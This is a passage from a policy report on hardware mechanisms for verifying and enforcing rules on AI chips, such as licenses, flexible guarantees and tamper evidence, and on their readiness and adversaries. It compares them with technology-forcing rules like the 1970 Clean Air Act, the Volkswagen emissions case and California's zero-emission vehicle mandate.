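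Some parts of these mechanisms are already in commercial products. Intel sells processors with features that customers unlock by paying for a license. Nvidia's H100 has secret keys fixed in it at the factory and loads only firmware that Nvidia has signed. Petrie and Aarne think a firmware update might add a simple licensing scheme to existing chips, but chipmakers would have to help because only they can sign the update.

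Buyers would have good reason to object, since whoever issues the licenses can shut down their data centers. Americans raised a similar fear in the 1990s about the Clipper chip, an encryption device with a built-in key for the authorities. One proposed remedy is to require signatures from several governments, so that no single country controls the licenses. Ansari rates this kind of shared control as speculative, partly because nobody has settled what happens when one of the governments doesn't respond.

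### Flexible guarantees

A meter or a license enforces one kind of rule, and the rules governments want may change faster than chips do. A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, would let governments change the rules without replacing the hardware. A "guarantee processor" sits between the AI chip and everything else, reads the data and instructions that pass through, and checks them against the current rules. A secure enclosure protects both processors from interference.

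The guarantee processor could sign a statement that a developer trained a model with fewer than a certain number of operations, without revealing anything else about the model. It could also block work that breaks the rules. The approved parties would change the rules by signing an update. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests that chips might have to install an update every three months or stop working.

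The guarantee processor is much less powerful than the chip it monitors, so it cannot repeat all the work. Petrie and Aarne propose that the developer declare each operation and that the guarantee processor recompute a random sample. They suggest giving it roughly 1/192 of the computing power of a Blackwell chip, enough to double-check one of the chip's 192 main processing units. Keeping a full record is harder. They estimate the log for a cluster of 100,000 chips would grow by a gigabyte every second, so the processors would have to share the checking and pass on summaries.

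Engineers have decades of experience with secure enclosures for small cryptographic processors. When Petrie and Aarne wrote, IBM and a company called Private Machines sold four devices with the highest rating under the main US certification scheme, and nobody had publicly broken them. It is unclear how well those devices would resist a state. AI chips are harder to enclose because they give off a lot of heat and technicians need to replace failed parts. An enclosure that destroys its contents when it detects an intrusion must also almost never raise a false alarm, because each one could cost the owner a chip worth tens of thousands of dollars.

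Petrie and Aarne guess that developers would ordinarily tolerate an extra cost of 1 or 2 percent, and 5 percent if regulations required it. Nobody knows whether a flexHEG could stay within those limits. Ansari points out that published research has not settled how much the chip would slow down if all its data had to pass through another processor.

Chips could not enforce some rules, however good the hardware became. For example, a chip does the same calculations to find flaws in a computer system whether its owner means to repair them or exploit them.

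### What became of the 2024 forecast

The August 2024 memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* predicted "compelling prototypes" by the end of 2025 if there was a consolidated research effort. It rated the components between 2 and 6 on the technology readiness scale and set a goal of raising them all to level 7 or higher.

According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024), donors including the investor Jaan Tallinn planned to give about $4.1 million for work on flexHEGs. The largest recipients were to be Earendil, with $1.34 million for two projects, and Amodo Design, with $1.23 million. TamperSec was to receive $461,000, and most of the rest was to go to universities and research institutes. In their April 2025 roadmap, Petrie and Aarne estimated that a working system would cost $10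 million to $100 million. Their estimates for the separate parts add up to roughly 50 to 90 person-years of work, not counting the work of combining them.

By April 2025, there was one early prototype, which took detailed measurements of a chip's power use. Power is a sensible place to start because an operator cannot easily fake the readings without altering the hardware, but the prototype is far from a chip that can guarantee anything about its work. Amodo Design has also published a first test of memory wiping, which Cankaya lists among the defenses against evasion and leaks in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*. A year after the power prototype, Ansari wrote that neither the flexHEG design nor Petrie's off-switch had reached fabrication. The public record suggests the forecast was too optimistic, though its condition was hardly met.

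Commercial security has moved faster. Confidential computing keeps data encrypted and isolated while a processor works on it, so that even the machine's owner cannot read it. Ansari lists its lack of support for work spread over several AI chips as a central limitation. That now looks out of date. BriefGlance's *Corvex Achieves Confidential Computing Milestone on NVIDIA HGX B200 Systems* (2026) reports that the company Corvex put encrypted communication between chips into production in March 2026. No law required this protection. Cloud customers wanted it, but they mostly need it against intruders and dishonest staff. Ansari cites RAND's warning that the security features on these chips do not protect the chip's own operation from physical attack.

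### How ready the mechanisms are

Ansari sorted 20 mechanisms into seven for monitoring, six for verification and seven for enforcement, and gave each a grade based on technology readiness level (TRL):

- **Currently deployable** (TRL 7 to 9) means that a working prototype or product exists.
- **Near-term** (TRL 4 to 6) means that engineers have work to do but need no fundamental research.
- **Requires R&D** (TRL 2 and 3) means that the idea is plausible but has no working prototype.
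- **Speculative** (TRL 1) means that there is a concept and no clear way to build it.

| Mechanism | Ansari's grade | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors' visits to data centers | Currently deployable | Takes many staff and cannot be continuous |
| Location checks in software | Near-term | Possible spoofing by a well-equipped attacker |
| Counting computation on the chip | Requires R&D | No working prototype built for the purpose |
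| Licenses enforced by hardware | Requires R&D | Long design times and slow replacement of older chips |
| Flexible guarantees | Requires R&D | Strong physical security could take several years |
| Disabling a chip remotely | Requires R&D, and speculative politically | Countries that import chips would resist foreign control |
| Training that needs several governments' approval | Speculative | No prototype and no agreed way to manage the keys |

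He graded the most advanced public version of each mechanism and took the more cautious view where his sources disagreed. The grades are one researcher's reading of the literature, and he acknowledges that secret work by companies or governments may be further along. Still, it is hard to dispute that a regulator can already inspect buildings and demand records, while the mechanisms that would matter most for a treaty between rivals are among the least developed.

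### Why a state is harder to stop than a smuggler

Ansari objects to treating "tamper-proof" as something a chip either is or isn't, because the answer depends on who is attacking it. He distinguishes three tiers of adversary:

1. **Commercial companies** want to avoid fees or reporting. They would mostly look for weaknesses in software, and existing protections such as signed firmware can deal with much of that.
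2. **Well-funded groups outside government**, working in countries that leave them alone, could also attack selected chips physically with equipment that anyone can buy.
3. **States** have specialized semiconductor laboratories and could take a chip apart to learn how it works.

A smuggler will give up if defeating the safeguard costs more than the chips earn, whereas a state can accept a loss, spend years on the problem, and ruin as many chips as necessary. Cankaya adds that attackers can practice in secret on copies of a system before they try the real one. A state also controls the territory where the chips are, so it can keep inspectors out and has no reason to prosecute the people breaking the safeguards.

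Laboratory attacks on individual chips are slow, which seriously limits what states can do with them. Ansari considers it economically implausible even for a state to alter thousands of chips one by one. He worries more about a hidden weakness introduced during design or manufacture, because it would affect every chip in a production run. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey that found no single check on design or manufacture sufficient against a highly capable adversary.

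This is why Ansari favors tamper-evident hardware. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) tries to make sure that inspectors would notice if nuclear material were diverted, not to make diversion physically impossible. Cankaya argues that a country that wants to keep its cheating secret will hold back if the chance of detection, multiplied by the harm it would suffer if caught, is greater than what it hopes to gain.

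Random inspection can make large-scale cheating risky at modest expense. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, suggest thorough tests on one finished device in a thousand. If a manufacturer secretly included 1,000 compromised devices, the chance that inspectors would test at least one is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. With 3,000 devices it rises to 95 percent. With a single device it is only 0.1 percent, and Aarne and Petrie note that one might be enough to steal a powerful model.

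Ansari's standard suits a treaty better than it suits export controls. A country that has signed an agreement and admitted inspectors has something to lose if they find a broken seal, but inspectors will never see smuggled chips, and the country that buys them has no agreement to break. Petrie and Aarne consider tamper evidence sufficient for checking what a chip has done, but say that guarantees about future use need an enclosure that disables the chip before an attacker can get around the rules. A mandate for licenses that keep working inside a hostile country would therefore need this more difficult kind of hardware.

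A foreign government may, in turn, fear that the safeguard itself contains a backdoor. Aarne and Petrie mention speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. They suggest that rival blocs could each supply a security processor and have the device lock if the two disagree, or jointly design one from scratch. Either would take longer than adapting Nvidia's existing products.

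Some researchers now want to avoid relying on the chip at all. Cankaya thinks that full protection against tampering by a highly capable adversary is "unlikely to be solved in the near future (if ever)." He would instead guard the data center and attach simple recording devices to its cables, so that inspectors could later demand an explanation for a random sample of the traffic. Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version of one such device in a few months. The approach needs the host country's consent, so it would do nothing about smuggled chips, but it might achieve a treaty's goal sooner than new chips would. A performance standard would allow either approach, while a law that required a processor on the chip would rule this one out.

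### When the cryptography itself is in doubt

Meters, licenses, flexible guarantees and ping-based location verification all depend on digital signatures. Ansari notes that Petrie counts cryptographic weaknesses, including long-term vulnerability to quantum computers, among the threats to his off-switch. Petrie's design uses elliptic-curve signatures, which a powerful enough quantum computer could forge.

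If someone broke the signature method, a forged license or meter reading might pass as genuine even if every chip's key had stayed secret. Chips are harder to switch to a new algorithm than websites, which can change through a software update. Ansari cites an industry group's warning that when experts retire an algorithm built into hardware, owners may have to replace the hardware. Petrie's off-switch is especially exposed because its public keys are wired into the chip and its circuits check one kind of signature.

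Petrie and Aarne recommended quantum-resistant signatures in 2025. A legislature could require such signatures from the start, together with a secure way to replace them. This would reduce the risk of ordering the industry to build millions of chips with a signature scheme that goes out of use before the chips do.

### Starting early without legislating too early

Ansari takes his timetable from an earlier study led by Onni Aarne. Leading chip firms would need 18 months to 4 years to develop a mechanism, and it would take another 4 years for enough chips to have it. If work began in April 2026, enough chips would therefore have the mechanism sometime between late 2031 and the spring of 2034. Ansari estimates that the concentration of chipmaking in a few allied countries, which makes a mandate enforceable, could erode by about 2032 in a pessimistic case and 2036 in an optimistic one.

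Petrie and Aarne estimate that mechanisms built into the chip's hardware would take 3.7 to 7.9 years, including 1 to 4 years for design and 2.7 to 3.9 years for new chips to replace old ones in leading AI development. Adding parts to existing machines or updating their firmware might take 2 to 4 years if it proved easy. They had hoped to have mechanisms ready by 2027, in time for the data centers that companies planned to build before 2030, but that date now looks out of reach for built-in hardware. A one-year deadline like the one in the Chip Security Act would be far too short for any of these approaches, and even the five years that Congress gave carmakers in 1970 would be tight.

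Ansari would fund the research first, because rules that depend on unready mechanisms "should not be enacted as if those mechanisms already exist." O'Gara and colleagues also support the research, which they say "cannot be purely reactive" because hardware changes take so long to reach production. But their argument for building tools that governments may later choose not to use does not extend to requiring them.

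*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* goes further by proposing that governments create demand for tamper protection. They could require it in export rules, in security standards for data centers, and in their own purchases of chips for sensitive work. This would be partly technology-forcing because, according to the report, no suitable standard for tamper protection on AI chips exists yet. But in the report's path toward full flexHEGs, governments impose a requirement once a design exists, so even the technology's main advocates do not propose mandating the whole system before anyone has built it.

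The best argument for a legal push is that outside researchers can design an enclosure or a network device, but Petrie and Aarne say that changing the AI chip or its firmware would take substantial help from the manufacturer. A grant to a university does not oblige Nvidia to provide that help. Waiting is also risky, because if chipmakers did nothing until a requirement arrived at the end of 2030, Aarne's estimate would put wide deployment between mid-2036 and the end of 2038, after even Ansari's optimistic window had closed.

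The harm from a premature mandate would depend on the adversary. A cloud company that falsified an early, imperfect meter would still have to answer to auditors and courts in its own country, so a regulator could learn from the first version and demand a better one. A hostile state would not face those auditors or courts, and a weak license would give officials false assurance about the chips they allowed to be exported.

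## The 1970 Clean Air Act and the catalytic converter

The Clean Air Act of 1970 is the standard evidence that technology-forcing regulation works, because the industry developed the catalytic converter to meet the act's limits on car exhaust. But carmakers met the hydrocarbon limit five years late and the carbon monoxide limit six years late. Congress relaxed the limit on nitrogen oxides and did not restore it until 1994. Still, according to a report published by the California Air Resources Board, almost all carmakers installed catalysts around 1975, the original deadline.

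### What Congress required

Under laws passed in 1965 and 1967, the federal health department could set only emission limits that were feasible. The department's secretary complained in 1967 that the state of the art would "meander along until some sort of regulation took it by the hand." The D.C. Circuit quoted him in *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), the main court ruling on the 1970 limits.

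On the last day of 1970, Congress replaced this approach with fixed targets. By model year 1975, emissions of hydrocarbons (mostly unburned fuel) and carbon monoxide (a poisonous gas) had to be 90 percent below the levels allowed in 1970. By model year 1976, nitrogen oxides, which help form smog, had to be 90 percent below their 1971 level. Lee and colleagues report the limits as 0.41 grams per mile for hydrocarbons, 3.4 for carbon monoxide and 0.4 for nitrogen oxides. A car had to stay within these limits for 50,000 miles, but its maker could choose how to meet them.

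The EPA could suspend the 1975 limits for one year, which Senator Howard Baker called a "realistic escape hatch." It could do so only if all four of these conditions held:

1. A suspension was essential to the public interest or to public health and welfare.
2. The company had made every good-faith effort to comply.
3. The company had shown that effective technology was not available in time.
4. Neither a study by the National Academy of Sciences nor other evidence showed that the technology was available.

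### What engineers already had in 1970

A catalytic converter is a canister in the exhaust system whose inner surfaces carry a metal such as platinum. The metal speeds up reactions that turn carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons into carbon dioxide and water. The engineer Eugène Houdry had invented a rudimentary version by the late 1950s, according to Live Science's *California declared war on smog in the 1970s*, but carmakers didn't adopt it.

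The settlement of the government's 1969 collusion lawsuit barred carmakers from sharing research on emission controls, which left what Vinsel, in *Establishing the State of the Art*, calls an "information vacuum." The EPA had to find out for itself what the industry could do, through technical assessments and hearings between 1972 and 1975.

Some of the best public evidence came from students. In August 1970, while Congress was still working on the bill, more than 40 university teams entered the Clean Air Car Race, a drive of about 3,600 miles from Massachusetts to California. A team from Wayne State University won in a Mercury Capri modified with help from Ford engineers and Engelhard, a catalyst manufacturer. The car emitted 0.19 grams of hydrocarbons and 1.48 grams of carbon monoxide per mile, less than half of what the law would soon allow, although the EPA later changed the test procedure.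 Its nitrogen oxide emissions were slightly above the limit in the Senate's bill.

Equitable Growth (2016) describes the Act's standards as ones "for which no technologies existed," which was true of cars on sale but not of prototypes. The prototypes still left a lot unproven. The Capri had covered a few thousand miles, not 50,000, and nobody had made converters for millions of cars. It also ran on unleaded gasoline from a support vehicle, because few filling stations sold any and lead ruins a catalyst. The converter therefore needed a second rule, for gasoline suppliers, and in December 1972 the EPA ordered them to make gasoline with almost no lead widely available by July 1974.

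### The request for another year

Volvo asked for a suspension in March 1972. The three big Detroit carmakers and International Harvester, which made light trucks, soon did the same. William Ruckelshaus, the head of the EPA, gathered results from 500 test vehicles. Only one had met both 1975 limits, and none had run for 50,000 miles with a complete control system. He still refused the requests because he predicted that the companies could probably comply.

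The prediction rested on a simple formula:

Emissions at 50,000 miles = emissions at 4,000 miles × deterioration factor

The deterioration factor measures how much dirtier a car's exhaust gets as the car ages. For Ford, the EPA used factors of 0.80 for hydrocarbons and 0.83 for carbon monoxide, which meant the exhaust would get cleaner with age. The National Academy of Sciences had used 2.5. With the EPA's factor, a car that emits 0.30 grams of hydrocarbons per mile at 4,000 miles would emit 0.24 grams at 50,000 miles and pass. With the Academy's, it would emit 0.75 grams, nearly twice the limit.

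The evidence on General Motors was weaker still. The company had done little testing of the catalyst the EPA considered most effective. The agency started with the emissions of General Motors cars without converters and assumed an Engelhard converter would clean them as well as it had cleaned the exhaust of other cars, mostly Fords.

The carmakers sued, and in February 1973 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, sent the decision back to the EPA. The judges agreed that the agency could count on future technical progress, but objected that it had not explained its assumptions or estimated how far off its forecast might be.

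The court also considered whether wrongly refusing to suspend the limits would do more harm than wrongly suspending them. George Allen, an EPA official, had argued that the agency could correct a mistaken refusal later by relaxing the limits, but probably could not undo a mistaken suspension once companies had relied on it. The court concluded that a mistaken refusal would do more harm, because relaxing the limits late would penalize the company that had made more progress toward meeting them. Ford seemed to be ahead of General Motors. If General Motors failed in 1974, the government was unlikely to shut down an industry that supported about one American job in seven, so it would probably relax the limits for everyone. Ford would then be selling cars that cost more and drove worse than they needed to under the relaxed limits.

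A year's suspension, by contrast, would do little environmental harm. The Academy expected only a small effect on total emissions, partly because 1974 cars were already much cleaner than uncontrolled ones. Strict limits might even backfire if drivers disliked the new cars and kept their old ones. The court concluded that wrongly refusing a suspension was riskier than wrongly granting one, so the EPA had to show that its forecast was reliable.

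The judges thought a limited safety valve made a strict rule fairer to enforce without weakening the law, and they expected the 1976 deadline to be absolute. Chief Judge David Bazelon agreed with the result but doubted that judges could assess the engineering. He would have required the EPA to let opponents challenge its methods before it decided.

### Interim limits and further delays

Ruckelshaus made a new decision in April 1973, which the U.S. Senate Committee on Public Works printed in *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency Regarding Suspension* (1973). He suspended the original limits for 1975 cars and set two interim standards, rather than requiring catalysts on every car or on none. The stricter standard would require catalysts on all passenger cars sold in California, where about a tenth of the country's new cars were sold. He thought most models could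 meet the standard for the rest of the country without catalysts.

Ruckelshaus worried about manufacturing as well as chemistry. If every company introduced converters on every model at once, a shortage of parts or a defect in assembly could stop production across the industry. Starting with California would give each company practice first. Ford and General Motors had already said that a limited introduction was feasible.

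The limits for new cars, in grams per mile, changed as follows:

| Model year | Hydrocarbons | Carbon monoxide | Nitrogen oxides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any controls | 8.7 | 87 | 3.5 |
| 1974 | 3.0 | 28 | 3.1 |
| Original requirement | 0.41 in 1975 | 3.4 in 1975 | 0.4 in 1976 |
| 1975, California | 0.9 | 9.0 | 2.0 |
| 1975–76, other states | 1.5 | 15 | 3.1 |
| 1977–79 | 1.5 | 15 | 2.0 |
| 1980 | 0.41 | 7.0 | 2.0 |
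| 1981 | 0.41 | 3.4 | 1.0 |

The 1970 limits were stricter than "90 percent" suggests, because 1970 cars already had some controls. Compared with an uncontrolled car, the limits required cuts of about 95 percent in hydrocarbons and 96 percent in carbon monoxide. Even the interim limits for 1975 roughly halved the amount of each that a new car could emit compared with 1974. Many companies also fitted catalysts to cars sold outside California, partly because cleaning the exhaust after it left the engine let engineers tune the engine for better fuel economy.

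Congress then delayed the remaining limits twice. In June 1974, after the Arab oil embargo, the Energy Supply and Environmental Coordination Act moved the hydrocarbon and carbon monoxide limits to 1977 and the nitrogen oxide limit to 1978. It also allowed the EPA to suspend the first two limits for another year. The agency did so in March 1975 because it was concerned that catalysts were producing sulfuric acid.

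In August 1977, manufacturers were about to start producing 1978 models that did not meet the limits, and Congress changed the law again. The court had warned about this kind of late rescue in 1973. Congress moved the hydrocarbon limit to 1980 and the carbon monoxide limit to 1981, and relaxed the nitrogen oxide limit from 0.4 to 1.0 grams, also for 1981. Some manufacturers could also get waivers for carbon monoxide and nitrogen oxides.

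Nitrogen oxides were the hardest of the three pollutants to control. The first converters added oxygen to carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons, but a catalyst has to remove oxygen from nitrogen oxides. A three-way catalyst does both at once, but only if the engine keeps the air-fuel mixture within a narrow range, which takes an oxygen sensor and electronic controls. The National Academies date the catalyst's introduction to 1978 and credit it with making compliance possible for all three pollutants.

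Some production cars with the three-way catalyst could meet the original 0.4-gram limit, but Congress had already relaxed it to 1.0 grams. Amendments passed in 1990 required a further 60 percent cut starting in 1994, which restored the 0.4-gram limit 18 years after its original date. The industry had been right that it could not meet the first deadline, but the relaxed limit stayed in place after the technical problem was solved.

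### Whether the law caused the inventions

The auto industry's record before 1970 gives little reason to think catalytic converters would have spread without the Clean Air Act. Few buyers would have paid extra for them, since everyone shares the benefit of cleaner air.

Gerard and Lave (2007) argue in *Experiments in technology forcing* that how a government implements a technology-forcing rule strongly affects whether new technology develops and spreads. The EPA granted two delays itself, in 1973 and 1975, using powers that Congress had given it, so their point that the agency depended on Congress for delays is only partly right. But carmakers could not expect these delays to bring back the old rules, because each one left in force a limit at least as strict as the previous one, with a stricter limit scheduled to follow.

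Lee, Veloso and Hounshell (2007) provide the most detailed statistical evidence in *Linking Induced Technological Change, Competitiveness and Environmental Regulation*. They searched US patent records by keyword and category and found 2,098 successful applications by firms for emission-control inventions between 1970 and 1998. They tested whether firms patented more when the rules were stricter. They measured strictness by the estimated cost of emission equipment per car, using either the previous year's figure or the average of the previous three years. The EPA estimated that cutting emissions by 90 percent cost about $746 per car.

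Patenting rose sharply in the early 1970s and fell from the middle of the decade. It stayed below 50 patents a year until the late 1980s, then rose again. The link between patenting and regulatory strictness was positive and statistically significant in 1970–73 and 1990–93, around the two laws that set demanding new targets, and was stronger in the earlier period. It was weakly negative in 1978–81, after Congress had delayed the limits. Lee and colleagues found the same positive link for carmakers and their suppliers, and a general rise in car patents did not explain it.

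The timing is good evidence that the law spurred invention, but not proof. Nearly all the major firms sold to the American market, so no comparable group escaped the rules. The measure of strictness, the cost of compliance, is also partly a result of innovation, because it depends on the devices that engineers invent. Patent counts also give equal weight to inventions of very different value. The slump in patenting in the late 1970s includes the years when the three-way catalyst reached the market, possibly because engineers had done the main inventive work earlier.

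*Forcing technological change* (Lee, Veloso and colleagues, 2010) drew on patents, expert interviews and engineering papers. It found that component suppliers were important innovators in the 1970s and that carmakers gradually took over the leading role. Catalyst makers led the development of the three-way converter. The law put the duty on carmakers, but it also created a large market for companies that could help them meet it.

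### When an agency may rely on a prediction

The courts returned to the question of unready technology in the D.C. Circuit's *Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc. v. U. S. Environmental Protection Agency* (*NRDC v. EPA*, 1981). The EPA had limited soot from diesel cars to 0.20 grams per mile starting in model year 1985, relying on the trap-oxidizer, a filter that catches soot and periodically burns it off. The best trap in the EPA's records caught about 55 percent of the soot and lasted 12,800 miles, but it needed to last 50,000. General Motors argued that nobody could say when a working system would exist.

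The court upheld the limit. It held that an agency acts reasonably in relying on a technology still under development if it does three things:

1. It answers any theoretical objections to the technology.
2. It identifies the major steps that engineers still have to complete.
3. It gives plausible reasons to believe that they can complete each step in the time available.

Nobody disputed that a trap-oxidizer could work in principle. The EPA had identified the remaining steps, which were to find a durable filter material, choose a way to burn off the soot and build an automatic control to start the burning. It cited rapid progress over the previous 18 months, several promising materials and the manufacturers' own statements that 1985 was possible. The agency did not have to solve every engineering problem in advance, because that would have limited it to requiring technology that already existed.

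The court was more lenient than in 1973 mainly because manufacturers had more time. They had about five years, roughly half for design and half for preparing production, and the EPA could still relax the limit before they committed to a design. In 1973, production was close, and the agency was trying to explain away test results that mostly showed failure.

The prediction was too optimistic, and in 1984 the EPA moved the 0.20-gram limit to model year 1987. The three-part test can show that an agency had good reasons for a forecast, but not that the forecast is right. The test applies to agencies rather than to Congress, which needed no such evidence when it wrote the 1970 limits into law.

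### The Volkswagen case

Regulators tested cars in a laboratory, with the wheels turning on rollers, and assumed that a car that passed would behave similarly on the road. Software made it possible for an engine to run differently during a test than on the road. In 1998, seven makers of heavy diesel engines agreed to pay $83.4 million in penalties after the government accused them of programming about 1.3 million engines to emit more nitrogen oxides on the highway than in tests.

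Volkswagen did much the same with its diesel cars. Its defeat devices detected a test from signals such as the position of the steering wheel. The D.C. Circuit had noted in 1981 that sending exhaust back through a diesel engine reduces nitrogen oxides but produces more soot. By weakening the emission controls during normal driving, Volkswagen could sell cars that passed the test while avoiding some of the extra fuel use, soot and wear that the controls would have caused.

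The first of these cars went on sale in the United States in 2008. In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University tested three diesel cars for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group that had expected American diesels to be clean. They drove the cars on ordinary roads with portable instruments on board. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times, although both had passed a laboratory test. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit.

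After the researchers published their results in 2014, Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled cars for a software update. California's regulators tested the updated cars and found that they still polluted too much. Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015, when regulators were refusing to approve its 2016 models. The EPA announced that month that about 482,000 American cars contained the cheating software and could emit up to 40 times the limit. The American total later rose to about 590,000, and Volkswagen said about 11 million cars worldwide were affected. In 2017 the company pleaded guilty and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties.

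The cheating lasted about seven years, even though regulators had learned from the 1998 case what to look for. It ended because the software could hide the pollution only when it detected a test, and anyone with the right instruments could measure the exhaust on the road. The researchers who did so did not need Volkswagen's help or its source code.

### The five questions

1. **Did a prototype exist?** Yes, for hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide, though nobody had shown that it would last 50,000 miles. Control of nitrogen oxides was less advanced, and that limit slipped the furthest.
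2. **Could the regulator measure success?** Yes, to a hundredth of a gram per mile in the laboratory. Measuring what cars emitted in everyday driving was harder, and regulators did too little of it.
3. **Did those who had to comply gain from failure?** Carmakers gained from each delay, although a late one could hurt a company that had prepared. Catalyst makers gained from success, which made them useful witnesses. In 1972 the EPA used its legal powers to get results from 116 test vehicles that catalyst and reactor manufacturers had run.
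4. **Who would try to defeat the mechanism?** Some manufacturers did, to save money and sell cars, and so did drivers who wanted cheaper leaded fuel. Both were within reach of American courts.
5. **What happened when the deadline was missed?** The EPA and Congress set weaker interim limits and later dates. The EPA never used its theoretical power to shut down the industry, and new cars kept getting cleaner while the original limits waited.

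## California's zero-emission vehicle mandate

In September 1990, California ordered the largest carmakers to start selling cars with no exhaust emissions. These cars had to make up 2 percent of each company's sales in the state from 1998, 5 percent from 2001 and 10 percent from 2003. The state dropped the first two targets before they took effect and let carmakers meet most of the third with gasoline cars. Even counting plug-in hybrids, which also burn gasoline, California did not reach 10 percent until 2021. Some people call the mandate a failure, and others credit it with starting the move to electric cars.

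### The 1990 rule

The mandate was a small part of a large package of exhaust limits. Regulators called it an "afterthought" and carmakers called it a "footnote," according to *The origin of California's zero emission vehicle mandate* (Collantes and Sperling, 2008), which draws on hearing transcripts, written submissions and about 50 interviews with people involved. The mandate applied at first to seven companies: Chrysler, Ford, General Motors, Honda, Mazda, Nissan and Toyota.

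The California Air Resources Board, the state's air-quality regulator, wanted zero-emission cars partly because they have no exhaust controls to wear out, whereas gasoline cars pollute more as their controls age. The board also expected so much growth in population and driving that cleaner gasoline cars would not be enough for Los Angeles. Its staff doubted that gasoline cars could meet the strictest of the new exhaust limits.

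State law required the board to be neutral about technology, so it wrote a performance standard that any zero-emission car could meet, though its staff had only battery cars in mind. One industry interviewee complained that the board was "mandating a new technology, and volume, and a schedule." The 1970 exhaust limits had set a required result and a deadline but had not required anyone to sell a new kind of car, and drivers barely had to notice the catalytic converter.

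### What regulators believed about batteries

Shortly before 1990, the board's staff had concluded that battery cars held little promise. A typical lead-acid battery stored about 35 watt-hours of energy per kilogram, compared with about 2,000 for gasoline.

They changed their minds after General Motors unveiled the Impact, a two-seat electric prototype, in January 1990. The company's chairman, Roger Smith, said it could reach 60 miles per hour in 8 seconds and go 124 miles on a charge. He also said the batteries would need replacing about every 20,000 miles, at a cost of $1,500. Staff members drove the car and were impressed. Collantes and Sperling think the test drive influenced the mandate more than Smith's speech did.

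The staff knew that lead-acid batteries would not be good enough. They expected better ones to come from the electronics industry and from the mandate itself. For two decades, carmakers had called exhaust limits infeasible and then met them, so the staff discounted their warnings.

Their cost estimates were poorly supported. They put the extra cost of an electric car at $1,350, or $3,500 at most, and assumed that cheaper maintenance would roughly pay for replacement batteries. Andrew Wortman, a board member with a background in industry, objected that an owner would have to spend $3,000 to $4,000 on new batteries every 15 months. At that rate, an owner would buy seven replacement sets over ten years, for at least $21,000. Nobody on the board seconded his motion to remove the mandate.

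The board also had no study of how many people would buy a car with a short range and a long charging time. General Motors expected the Impact to make up about 0.5 percent of its sales, a quarter of the share the rule required in its first year.

The rule called for a review every two years, and senior managers at General Motors expected to use those reviews to negotiate the percentages down. Gerard and Lave found the same credibility problem in car safety rules. But managers who supported the Impact welcomed the mandate because it helped them justify spending more on the car.

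### The retreat from battery cars

In 1995 the board asked a panel of independent experts to assess the batteries, and the panel concluded that advanced ones were unlikely to be commercially available before about 2000. In March 1996 the board dropped the requirements for 1998 to 2002 and kept the 10 percent target for 2003. In exchange, the seven companies agreed to run an on-road demonstration of up to 3,750 electric cars with advanced batteries and to sell cleaner gasoline cars nationwide.

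General Motors turned the Impact into the EV1 and began leasing it in late 1996. The company built about 1,100, then took the cars back and destroyed most of them.

In 1998 the board allowed carmakers to meet 6 of the 10 percentage points with extremely clean gasoline cars. Each of these earned a fifth of a credit, so they would have to make up 30 percent of a company's sales to cover all 6 points. In January 2001 the board planned to cut back the near-term requirement for zero-emission cars and give a larger role to hybrids, natural gas cars and fuel-cell cars, which make electricity from hydrogen (SEJ, *CA to Change Zero-Emission Vehicle Requirements*, 2001).

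General Motors, DaimlerChrysler and a group of dealers then challenged the rule in court. The board had tied some of the credits for hybrids to their efficiency, and the plaintiffs argued that this made the mandate a fuel-economy rule, which only the federal government may issue. In June 2002 a federal judge blocked the mandate for the 2003 and 2004 model years.

In 2003 the board removed the references to fuel economy and postponed the start to 2005. It also offered carmakers an alternative under which the large companies together would build 250 fuel-cell cars by 2008 and 25,000 between 2012 and 2014. The companies settled their lawsuits. But hydrogen cars proved no easier, and Automotive Fleet reported that carmakers were soon asking for more time to reduce costs and complaining that nobody had built the fueling stations. In 2008 the board cut the 25,000 to 7,500 and let plug-in hybrids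 make up the difference.

### The return to batteries and the 2035 target

By 2012 lithium-ion batteries had made electric cars practical, and the board set rising requirements through 2025. California Air Resources Board (2020) credits a "resurgence of battery technology" with allowing carmakers to offer moderately priced models. In 2022 the board adopted a much stricter rule, Advanced Clean Cars II, which required 35 percent of new cars to be zero-emission in model year 2026, 68 percent in 2030 and 100 percent in 2035, with a limited role for plug-in hybrids.

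The next table compares the 1990 targets with actual sales. The sales figures include plug-in hybrids, which would not have met the 1990 definition. Fully electric cars alone passed 10 percent of sales about a year after the combined figure did.

| Year | 1990 rule | Share of new cars sold |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 2% | Close to zero |
| 2003 | 10% | Close to zero |
| 2020 | 10% | 8% |
| 2021 | 10% | 12% |
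| 2022 | 10% | 19% |
| 2024 | 10% | 25% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 10% | 19% |

Fully electric cars account for 16.3 percent of sales in California and 6.4 percent nationally, according to the latest figures in the California Energy Commission's *California ZEV Sales Maintain Strong Performance in Q3 as 12,000 Drivers Benefit* (2026). Claims Journal's *California Hybrid Market Share Hits Record as EV Registrations Decline* (2026) reports that ordinary hybrids have reached a record 22.8 percent of registrations in the state.

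### How tradable credits work

From the start, a carmaker that sold more zero-emission cars than its quota required could save the extra credits for later or sell them to a competitor. Small companies had no quota but could still earn and sell credits. A carmaker that fell short could pay a fine of $5,000 per missing car instead.

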